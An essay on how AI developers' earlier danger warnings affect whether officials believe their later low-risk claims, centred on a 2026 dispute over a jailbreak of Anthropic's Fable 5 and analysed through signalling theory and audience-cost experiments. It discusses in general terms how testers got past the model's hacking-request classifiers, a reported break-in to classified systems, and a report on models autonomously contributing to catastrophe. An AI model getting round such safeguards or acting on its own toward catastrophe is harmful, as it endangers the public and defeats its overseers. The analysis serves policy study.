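# When AI developers warn of danger and later claim low risk: the cost to their credibility

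## Warnings, reassurances and the officials who hear both

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, disagreed about how dangerous one of those models was. Anthropic had warned since April that its strongest models could hack software better than almost any human. When researchers at Amazon got past the protections on a public version, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told officials that the flaw was minor, but the government restricted the model anyway. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a company which had lobbied for its model to be regulated as a cyberweapon could hardly deny that a way past its protections was serious.

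AI developers often warn that their technology is becoming dangerous and later say that a particular model, flaw or incident carries little risk. The question is how the earlier warning affects whether people believe the later claim, especially the officials who have to act on it. This is separate from whether the developer contradicted itself and whether it was right about the risk. A developer can be consistent and correct and still not be believed, or be believed when its claim is false.

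### Terms

A *warning* is a developer's public statement that its technology, or one of its models, could cause serious harm. Anthropic (2026) issued one in April when it announced the model Claude Mythos Preview, writing that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A *reassurance* is a developer's later statement that a specific model, flaw or incident carries little risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* contains one. The company wrote that it had watched a demonstration of the bypass, and that the demonstration had turned up "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

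*Capability* means what a model can do when nothing restrains it. *Safeguards* are the training, filters, monitoring and access limits that a developer adds to prevent misuse, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains once they are in place. In June, for example, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software, with its hacking abilities unblocked. Fable 5 went to everyone, with *classifiers* attached, which are separate AI systems that check for requests about hacking or biology and redirect them to a weaker model. The two products had the same capability but different residual risk, and Anthropic put Fable 5's at about the level of models already on the market.

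A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class, so a user could get help with a wide range of cyberattacks. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a precaution, and it calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only those requests.

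*Uplift* is the extra help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious if no other tool could find it at the time. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same result today would rate zero. A developer that claims low uplift is therefore making a claim about other available tools as well as its own model.

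A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy setting out which safeguards are required at each level of capability. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Developers may add such safeguards when they are only unsure whether a model is dangerous. In 2025, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the scientific report of the same name, major developers released models with heightened safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

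### How a warning and a reassurance can both be true

Sometimes the warning concerns future models and the reassurance concerns present ones. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In September 2026 a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The warning concerned a "superintelligence" that might arise once AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as quoted by Gaydio.

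These estimates are consistent only if the danger rises steeply, with most of it coming from systems that nobody has built yet. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance of extinction is about 1% a year, which hardly anyone would call low. Hubinger's argument does place most of the risk in future systems. It also means that the reassurance applies only for a short time, because "present models" refers to a different set of models every few months, and Hubinger wrote that self-improvement "is happening faster than we thought".

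Some earlier analysis supported the low estimate. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report from outside. That is better than a bare assertion, but a judgement about the models of 2025 does not necessarily apply to those of September 2026.

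The warning spread much further than the reassurance. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) gave both estimates in its summary but only the alarming one in its headline, and the Axios account left out the low one. Axios compared Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is fairer than it may look. Most passengers would want to get off, even though they had heard nothing bad about the plane they were on, because they would be judging the manufacturer as well as the plane.

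In other cases the warning is about the model's raw capability and the reassurance is about the product with safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it said in one post that the model could do serious damage without safeguards and that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". These claims are consistent but easy to misread. The dangerous abilities were still in the model, behind a filter, although Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), suggests they had gone. The reassurance therefore depended on the filter working. A universal jailbreak for hacking would have turned Fable 5 back into something close to Mythos 5, and the original warning would then have applied to a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

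A developer may also warn about a class of hazards and reassure people about a single finding. Someone who believes that AI-assisted hacking could cripple a power grid can consistently believe that one prompt, which gets a model to list some old bugs, matters very little. Anthropic's published draft scale gives a jailbreak with no uplift the lowest rating, however alarming the general subject. But a single finding is also evidence about the class. An official who learns that testers got past a model's safeguards within days of its launch will reasonably wonder what the next tester will find, and carefully explaining why this particular flaw is harmless would not resolve that concern.

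### What a contradiction would look like

None of these readings applies when a developer's two statements concern the same model, safeguards, hazard and evidence. Suppose a company announces on Monday that its model, even with filters, could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. On Friday, having run no new tests, it says the same filtered model gives novices no real help. At least one of those statements is false or was made with more confidence than the evidence justified.

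To compare a developer's warning with its later reassurance, a reader can ask which model each was about, whether each referred to the model with or without its safeguards, what harm each concerned, and what the developer learned in between. A developer can change its mind on new evidence without contradicting itself, but it should be able to point to that evidence.

Anthropic came close to failing this test in June 2026. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, every other developer "have yet to develop". One week later, it declared its safeguards robust enough. Both statements concern safeguards against the same misuse of the same class of model, so only something that happened during that week could reconcile them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level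 model for general use* (2026) remarked on the speed of a longer shift, from restricting the model to selling a public version in less than three months.

Something may have changed. The company said that testers inside and outside government had been attacking Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch, so the safeguards existed in some form on 2 June. "Develop" could plausibly have meant "finish and validate". But the launch post did not explain the change, and a sceptical official could conclude that one of the statements had been careless.

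Passing the test would not have shown that Fable 5 was safe, because a developer can be consistent and still be wrong both times, for instance if it overrates its filters from the start.

### Why officials depend on the developer's word

An official who hears a reassurance can seldom test it alone, because the developer has the model, the test results and the staff who understand them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how it performed in internal tests, and policymakers often do not. Models that a company uses only in-house are even harder to assess. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts such as the amount of computing power used in training to establish that a law covers a developer, but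 has no authority to demand those facts until it has established that.

Some of this secrecy has a good reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that companies may hold back details of their systems because criminals and hostile states could use them to break the safeguards. The details an outsider needs to judge a filter properly are often the ones that would help an attacker defeat it, which is an argument for showing them to selected outsiders in confidence. Developers' promises to share such information with governments can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks one company down for such wording. The company says it will "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities "where appropriate" if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

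*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a policy of "trust but verify", which respects developers' knowledge of their own technology while making sure that others can validate their claims. But verification takes time. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that in the Fable 5 dispute, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about the jailbreak on a Thursday, and on Friday the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to respond. Anthropic published its full comparison with other companies' models eighteen days later. The government also held something back: Anthropic complained that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

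Audiences vary greatly in how much they can check, and security officials can check the most. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests Anthropic's models before release, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the executive order behind such testing is voluntary. Intelligence agencies can try a jailbreak themselves. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the Fable 5 finding, and the agency replied that it believed removing the guardrails was possible, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Such a check can show that a bypass works, but to measure uplift, the agency would also have to run the same tasks on rival models.

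Legislators mostly hear test results second-hand. In June 2026 a claim spread that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. It came from Senator Mark Warner, who was relaying what the agency's director had told him about an exercise. According to *The Once and Future Fable 4*, the quotation came from a series of misunderstandings, but the real result was still a big deal. To judge a reassurance about Mythos, a senator would first have had to find out what the test was.

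Regulators rely on documents, which they receive only where a law entitles them to any. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state and to renew it every two years. California's law, SB 53, has no such register and leaves regulators to identify the companies themselves. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that filings under such laws could cover the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of in-house models. Filings let a regulator compare a company's statements over time and spot any conflicts, but they are much less useful for judging the quality of the underlying tests.

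Outside evaluators can attack a model directly, which makes them the best independent check available, but they need the developer's permission and must work to its timetable. Britain's AI Security Institute had only a brief initial period to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, though Anthropic says it still made progress towards a universal jailbreak. In September, Nairobi Law Monthly cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

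Investors can study a company's finances but learn little from them about its filters. They also have reason to suspect both warnings and reassurances, since a warning can advertise a product's power and a reassurance protects its sales. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing, and Axios found that many people thought it was either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

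The public can use the product and notice what it refuses to do, but cannot see the tests or the model without its safeguards. To them a reassurance is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check. They can, however, check what the company said before, which takes no special access or expertise. Sacks relied on that check in his argument against Anthropic.

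## What signalling theory predicts about a developer's word

When Sacks held Anthropic's old warnings against its new reassurance, he was making a kind of inference that economists and political scientists have studied closely in signalling theory. The theory covers cases where a sender knows something that a receiver has to act on, and the receiver has reason to doubt the sender because their interests differ. Here the sender is a developer and the receiver is an official deciding whether a model should stay on the market. The founding works are mostly about job applicants, salesmen and governments close to war, so they need some adapting to fit this case.

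### What officials can learn from words alone

Cheap talk can carry some information even when the speaker has a stake in the answer. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who can say anything without penalty. They found that the sender reports only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that the message is more informative when sender and receiver want similar things.

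Suppose a flaw's seriousness is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The official wants the strictness of the response to match the seriousness, and the developer always prefers a response 10 points more lenient. If the developer reported an exact number, it would be 10 points too low. The official would learn to add 10, the developer would lower its number further, and soon the official could learn nothing from exact numbers.

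However, a developer can still report credibly with two words, "minor" for flaws below 70 and "serious" for flaws above it. An official who hears "minor" responds at 35, the middle of that range, and one who hears "serious" responds at 85. A developer whose flaw is at exactly 70 wants a response of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it has no reason to prefer one word. Below 70 it prefers to say "minor" and above 70 "serious", so it tells the truth, but its "minor" covers 70% of the scale. If it wanted a response 25 points below the flaw's level instead of 10, "minor" would cover the whole scale and the official would learn nothing. An official can therefore discount the word "minor" without thinking that the developer is lying.

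Officials can also learn from a developer's silence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a sender who can withhold facts but cannot misstate them, perhaps because a law punishes false claims. He gave the example of a regulated firm facing its regulator. Sanford Grossman published a similar analysis that year. Suppose developers run a safety test scored from 1 to 10, where 10 is safest, and can publish or withhold the result. If officials assumed that a silent developer had an average score of 5.5, every developer with a 6 or better would publish. The silent ones would then average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would publish too. This continues until only developers with the lowest score have no reason to publish. Officials can therefore assume the worst about a withheld result, and a developer who knows this does best to disclose everything.

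Milgrom's result depends on disclosure having no downside for the developer and on the official noticing when something is missing. Neither condition holds reliably for AI. A developer with a very good filter may still keep quiet about it for security reasons, and an official who does not know which tests a company ran cannot tell when it has left one out. Requiring developers to list their tests would help with the second problem, even if the results stayed confidential, because officials would know what to ask for.

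### When a warning identifies a candid developer

An earlier warning could make a reassurance more believable by showing what sort of company the developer is. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when a signal can do this. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see the applicant's education. In Spence's numerical example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half as much, counting effort as well as money. Education does not raise anyone's output.

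Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so that qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. If the requirement is more than one unit of education, qualifying costs the less productive workers more than they would gain, so they don't qualify. If it is less than two units, the more productive workers still gain by qualifying. Any requirement between one and two units therefore sorts the workers perfectly. Employers learn nothing from a requirement below one unit, because everybody meets it, or from one above two, because nobody does.

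In Spence's model, education separates more productive workers from less productive ones only because it costs the two groups different amounts. Spence called this the critical assumption. If a signal costs everyone the same, employers can't use it to tell the groups apart, however expensive it is. By the same logic, the cost of an AI company's warning shows that it is sincere only if an insincere company would have found the warning too costly to make. People sometimes overlook this when they argue that a warning must be sincere because it was costly.

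A warning can bring a developer publicity and perhaps favourable rules, such as requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Against that, it may frighten off customers and invite restrictions later. An insincere developer loses by copying a candid one's warnings only if

publicity + favourable rules < lost sales + later restrictions.

A candid developer gains and loses about as much by warning of danger as a less candid one, so it needs some other reason to warn. It may care about the harm itself, or it may have planned to restrict the model anyway, so that the warning costs it few sales. Without such a reason, neither company warns.

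The inequality can also stop holding over time. If officials begin to trust the reassurances of companies that have issued warnings, that trust becomes another benefit of warning, and insincere companies have more reason to issue warnings too. In Spence's account, employers keep their beliefs about education only as long as the workers they hire confirm them. Officials would need similar confirmation of their beliefs about warnings, which is much harder to get when the warning concerns a catastrophe that may never happen.

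### Admission or advertisement

People who take developers' warnings at face value usually treat them as admissions against interest. A company that sells AI wants its customers and regulators to feel safe, so if it says its product is dangerous, it probably believes it. Calvert's 1985 analysis of political advice supports this reasoning. An adviser who is biased towards a policy will recommend it unless the evidence against it is very strong, so the listener learns much more from a recommendation against the policy than from one in favour. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy and concluded that a biased adviser's unexpected advice can alert a leader to dangers in a way that neutral advice cannot.

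Calvert also showed that a rational decision maker may do well to consult sources who share their leanings. For example, an official inclined to leave a model on the market expects critics to object and will probably not change course when they do, but an admission from the developer that the model is dangerous might change the official's mind.

A dispute at OpenAI in 2023 shows how much weight such statements can carry. Sam Altman, the chief executive, objected to *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper that Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. He thought it criticised OpenAI's safety efforts and praised Anthropic's. In an email seen by The New York Times, he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Readers notice such criticism because board members normally defend their company.

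Others think that warnings are marketing, or a bid for regulation that suits the company. Heidy Khlaaf, for instance, said that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself, in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. On this view, the company profits from alarm, so its warnings are no more surprising than any other advertisement.

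Developers' lobbying poses a problem for both views. According to *Artificial Guarantees*, the campaign group ControlAI's list of companies' statements and actions, Anthropic lobbied against the enforcement of AI safety standards in California, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years. ControlAI presents this as hypocrisy. But it is also evidence against the simplest version of the regulation theory, because a company that issued warnings in order to be regulated would not oppose regulation. It might, however, want some rules and oppose others. A company that warns of danger and then resists restrictions also reduces what it stands to lose from its warning, which makes the warning weaker evidence of candour.

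The same warning can also hurt a company with one audience and help it with another. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, notes that a public signal may mean different things to different receivers. A cautious customer may take a warning as a reason not to buy, while an investor may take it as a sign that the company has the strongest model. Rosenstock also notes that signals can mislead unintentionally. An official can therefore decide that a warning carried little information without accusing the company of bad faith.

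If a company habitually exaggerates danger, as the marketing theory holds, then by Calvert's logic officials should find its claim that a flaw is minor unusually convincing only if the company still profits from alarm when it makes the claim. By then it usually does not. Alarm may help an opportunistic company sell a model that is about to launch, but once a regulator is considering withdrawal, reassurance helps to keep the model on sale. Neither the warning nor the reassurance is therefore against the company's interest at the time.

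### Promises and sacrifices

Developers can also try to make their word credible through their actions. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a political leader to make a threat or promise credible. A leader can *tie hands* by making a public commitment that would be punished at home if broken. Political scientists call this punishment an *audience cost*, and experiments have since tried to measure it. A leader can also *sink costs* by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's analysis, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do not always behave this way and left open the question of why.

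Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in when the cost is incurred and whether it depends on what happens later. A leader incurs a sunk cost now, whatever happens next, but incurs a tied-hands cost later, and only after breaking a commitment. Two other combinations are possible. A leader incurs *instalment costs* later, whatever happens, and *reducible costs* now, but can recover the reducible costs by keeping its word. In *Decoding Intentions*, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

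A developer ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its models, an example CSET gives, or when it publishes a safety framework that critics can later quote back at it. Spending on tests is a sunk cost. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland policy centre CPPPE, the company had no intention of releasing that model to the public. Anthropic could not recover the work that went into the document, whether or not anyone believed the warning.

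Keeping the model off general sale was an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue every month it did so. CSET gives the same classification to Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. As an example of a reducible cost, CSET gives investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand. The developer pays for the research first, and may recover some of the money if the resulting product is easier to fix and to sell. The filters on Claude Fable 5 were a similar kind of cost. They took money to build and test, but allowed Anthropic to sell a version of Mythos to everyone.

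Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
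|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, but can recover the cost by keeping its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when the sender could recover it, possibly because people otherwise took a small sacrifice as a sign that the sender was unwilling to make a large one. High costs worked better, although for instalment costs the improvement over a free threat was too small to rule out chance. If people judge companies the same way, developers are unlikely to gain much credibility from token sacrifices.

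I would not lean on the ranking of the four types, though.

With no cost attached, all four threats are equivalent, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore changed ratings by more than a point, a larger effect than a high cost had in three of the four experiments.

Commitments that tie the sender's hands can also weaken over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they found two problems that also apply to companies. First, the sender may later have much more to gain from breaking its word, so a penalty that looks large today may not deter it. Second, the sender itself may change, as new people take over or the old ones change their aims. A start-up's founders may sincerely make a safety promise that later managers,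 with far more revenue at stake, are less willing to keep.

*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) argues that states generally avoid tying their hands, preferring flexible commitments because a binding one could drag them into the wrong war. Developers similarly worry about binding themselves while their rivals stay free. Early in 2026 Anthropic loosened its safety policy, committing only to match competitors' safety efforts. The Next Web reports that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Officials judging how much a commitment proves should first check what would allow the developer to abandon or weaken it.

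### How trust and stakes combine

A simple example shows how an official might weigh a developer's reassurance. Someone has found a flaw in a model's safeguards, and the official initially puts the chance that it is serious at 30%. The developer may be candid or opportunistic. A candid developer reports honestly but mistakes 5% of serious flaws for minor ones and 5% of minor flaws for serious ones. An opportunistic developer calls every flaw minor.

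Suppose the developer calls a flaw minor, and the official is 80% sure that the developer is candid. Of 1,000 such flaws, 300 are serious and 700 are harmless. A candid developer would call 15 of the serious flaws minor, and an opportunist would call all 300 minor. Weighting those figures by 80% and 20% gives 72. The same calculation for the harmless flaws gives 672. The official would therefore hear "minor" 744 times, and the flaw would be serious in 72 of those cases, or about 10%. If the official is only 30% sure that the developer is candid, the chance that the flaw is serious is about 24%, not much below the 30% the official started with.

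Whether to withdraw the model depends on the stakes as well. Withdrawal has a cost, such as lost business and disruption for users, and leaving a seriously flawed model on the market causes some larger harm. If the official simply compares expected losses, withdrawal is justified when

probability that the flaw is serious > cost of withdrawal ÷ harm from a serious flaw.

If the harm is 5 times the cost, the threshold is 20%. The official then withdraws the distrusted developer's model, at 24%, but not the trusted developer's, at 10%, so the outcome depends on trust. If an earlier warning has persuaded the official that the harm would be 20 times the cost, the threshold falls to 5%, and the official withdraws the model in both cases.

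| Official's confidence that the developer is candid | Chance of a serious flaw after hearing "minor" | Harm 5 times the cost | Harm 20 times the cost | Harm 50 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| 80% | 10% | Leave | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| 100% | 2.2% | Leave | Leave | Withdraw |

A warning can affect how officials respond to a later reassurance by changing both how much they trust the developer and how high they think the stakes are. These effects can work against each other. A developer that warns sincerely, against its own interests, may earn officials' trust and still find them less willing to act on its reassurances, because it has convinced them that a mistake would be terrible. CSET notes that signals can be inadvertently costly, and this is one way that can happen.

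The effect is larger than it may seem. When the harm is 5 times the cost, the official must be about 45% sure that the developer is candid before leaving the model alone. An official who starts at 30% would reach that level after a warning if candid developers were about twice as likely as opportunistic ones to issue it. But if the warning also raises the official's estimate of the harm to 20 times the cost, the official must be about 93% sure. Candid developers would then have to be about 31 times as likely as opportunistic ones to issue the warning, and few public statements are nearly that informative.

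An official who is certain that the developer is candid still puts the chance of a serious flaw at 2.2%, because candid developers make mistakes. If the harm would exceed about 45 times the cost of withdrawal, the official should withdraw the model despite trusting the developer. The developer may feel accused of lying, even though the government has only judged that it could be wrong.

Sacks's argument about Fable 5 makes most sense as a claim about the stakes. If Anthropic was right that its model should be regulated as a cyberweapon, then even a modest chance of a serious bypass mattered, and officials could conclude this without thinking the company dishonest. An official who dismisses a company's warnings as marketing has reason to trust the company less, but cannot consistently cite those warnings as proof of danger and needs other evidence that the stakes are high.

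### What the example omits

In reality, officials hear from a developer repeatedly, unlike the official in the example, and each reassurance affects how they hear the next. Suppose the official is 80% sure that the developer is candid, and a flaw it called "minor" turns out to be serious. The official's confidence falls to about 17%. If the flaw turns out to be harmless, confidence barely changes, at about 79%, because an opportunist would have said "minor" too. Under these assumptions, reassurances can lower trust but not raise it. A developer earns trust by sometimes saying "serious", which an opportunist never does.

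A more patient opportunist would notice this and admit to a few serious flaws when doing so would do it little harm. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, examined relationships in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and at some point they may benefit from exploiting that reputation. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that even slight uncertainty about a player's motives can make a reputation worth building.

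A developer's good record is least reassuring to officials when much depends on a single statement. A developer that has been honest about small flaws may have been honest by conviction, or may have been saving its credibility for a launch worth more than its reputation. Spence left reputation out of his signalling model because most job applicants enter the market too seldom to build one, but it matters a great deal for the leading AI developers, which deal with the same officials month after month.

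In the example, the official cannot check the developer's claim. Suppose a government laboratory runs a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the flaw is serious, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the developer's. If the test finds nothing serious, the official who was only 30% sure of the developer's candour lowers the estimate from 24% to about 3%. That is almost as low as complete trust would bring it, and below the 5% threshold, which 80% trust in the developer was not enough to reach. A fairly good independent test can therefore help a distrusted developer more than years of careful statements, if there is time to run it.

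Finally, the official in the example cares only about expected harm and the downsides of withdrawal, but real officials also care about blame. If a model they left on the market helps someone attack a hospital, everyone will know who approved it, whereas if they withdraw a harmless model, the public may never learn that it was harmless. This lowers their threshold for withdrawal even if their beliefs about the flaw stay the same. Officials may also have quarrels with a company that are unrelated to the flaw. The Next Web recounts that in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An official who already wanted to restrain the company could have withdrawn its model however likely the flaw was to be serious.

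## Experiments on backing down and studies of false alarms

Fearon's argument about tied hands depends on audiences punishing leaders who go back on their word. Since 2007 political scientists have tested whether audiences do this, using survey experiments mostly about American presidents who threaten to use force and then don't. Researchers on weather forecasting have studied whether people stop responding to warnings after several false alarms. Participants in these studies judged presidents or forecasters, so the results apply to AI developers only by analogy.

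### The penalty for backing down

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) surveyed 1,127 American adults about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades its neighbour. Some read that the president had stayed out, while others read that the president had threatened to push the invader back and then done nothing. American troops stayed home in both versions, but the empty threat lowered approval of the president by 16 percentage points. When asked why they disapproved, 72% of respondents cited the president "saying one thing and doing another".

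The penalty was larger when the president had escalated the crisis further before backing down. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) found that a president's rhetoric alone could change the size of the penalty. If audiences judge developers similarly, a company that compares its model to a weapon has more to lose by playing down a flaw than one that describes the same abilities in plain terms.

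People might punish a leader for an empty threat because they dislike inconsistency or weakness. To separate these two motives, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, added a scenario in which a president promises to stay out of a war and then joins it, which is inconsistent but hardly weak. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014 and randomly assigned each to one of six versions of the story.

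| What the president said | What the president did | Reason for the change | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | No change | 51% |
| Would intervene | Stayed out | None given | 29% |
| Would intervene | Stayed out | New information | 65% |
| Would intervene | Intervened | No change | 53% |
| Would stay out | Intervened | None given | 41% |
| Would stay out | Intervened | New information | 51% |

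A president who reversed course without explanation lost 22 points for backing out of a threat and 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out. The second loss may be smaller because people took the promise to mean "for now". They were also more likely to assume, without being told, that a president who joined a war after promising to stay out had learned something new.

The second penalty, for joining a war after promising to stay out, is also less certain. When Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in 2021, they again found a penalty for backing out, but none for joining (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022).

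A developer that warns about a model and then calls a flaw in it minor is more like the president who backs out, since it moves from alarm to calm, while one that promises to hold a model back and then releases it is more like the president who joins the war. On this evidence, the first reversal is more reliably unpopular, at least when nobody explains it.

### Giving a reason for the change

Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, tested whether a president could avoid the usual penalty for backing down by citing new information. According to Levy and colleagues, 39% of their participants approved of a president who made a threat and then backed down for this reason, and 33% approved of one who never got involved. The difference could have been due to chance, but the penalty did not appear.

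Levy and colleagues found a much larger effect. For the president who backed out, new information raised approval from 29% to 65%, which was 14 points higher than for the president who had stayed out all along. For the president who joined the war, it raised approval by only 10 points, enough to cancel the penalty but not to produce a reward. The new information came with the agreement of military experts, so a follow-up survey tested the two separately. Both reduced the penalty, and new information reduced it slightly more than expert agreement did.

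Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that President Trump could reduce the penalty for backing down by justifying his decision, even among his opponents. Party loyalty therefore does not seem to prevent a justification from working.

A developer should find it easier than a president to give such a reason. A threat is about what the speaker will do, whereas a warning is mostly a claim about the world, and people expect claims about the world to change with the evidence. Anthropic could have used this defence in June 2026, but it did not explain why it now thought its safeguards were good enough.

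However, the 65% figure is probably close to a best case. Participants were told as fact that the president had received new information and that experts agreed. An official dealing with a developer has only the developer's word for such claims, and other people will offer less flattering explanations for the reversal.

In *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?*, Robison (2021) studied what happens when politicians explain their controversial actions. He ran three experiments, with 1,816, 1,611 and 1,214 participants. In the first, a fictional state legislator voted for a budget that cut education spending in the legislator's own district. The third used real reversals, including Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's move from supporting gun rights to supporting gun control. She said she had learned more about the consequences of gun violence, while her opponents said she wanted to please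 her party's leaders.

An explanation often improved people's opinion of the politician when nobody contradicted it. The benefit disappeared when someone suggested a selfish motive, even if that person was a political rival with little credibility. Members of the politician's own party were often unpersuaded too.

This is discouraging for developers, because people can nearly always point to a selfish motive. When Anthropic called the Fable 5 flaw minor, anyone could point out that the company wanted to keep selling the model. Robison's participants judged politicians, whom many people already consider self-serving, so the effect may be weaker for a company with a better reputation. Even so, the finding gives developers another reason to publish evidence that others can check, since a reproducible test result does not depend on the company's motives.

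### When the audience disliked the warning

Some of the penalty in these experiments may come from people who object to the president making a threat at all. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call this a *belligerence cost* and distinguish it from the *inconsistency cost* of failing to follow through.

To separate the belligerence cost from the inconsistency cost, an experimenter needs a third president, who makes the threat and carries it out. The belligerence cost is the difference in approval between the president who stays out and the one who carries out the threat, and the inconsistency cost is the difference between the one who carries it out and the one who abandons it. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the relative size of the two costs depends heavily on whom the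 leader answers to.

Levy and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this calculation. Approval was 51% for staying out and 53% for carrying out the threat, so on average there was no belligerence cost, and inconsistency accounted for the whole penalty. But the average can hide opposite reactions if hawks prefer the president who fights and doves prefer the one who stays out. Hawks mainly worry that inconsistency will damage their country's reputation, while doves worry as much about a reputation for belligerence.

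Developers' audiences are split in a similar way. An official who thought from the start that talk of AI as a cyberweapon was irresponsible would have thought less of the company when it issued the warning. That official's hostility to a later reassurance would look like a reaction to inconsistency, but the official would also have been hostile to a more consistent company. An official who welcomed the warning would have more reason to mind the change in position.

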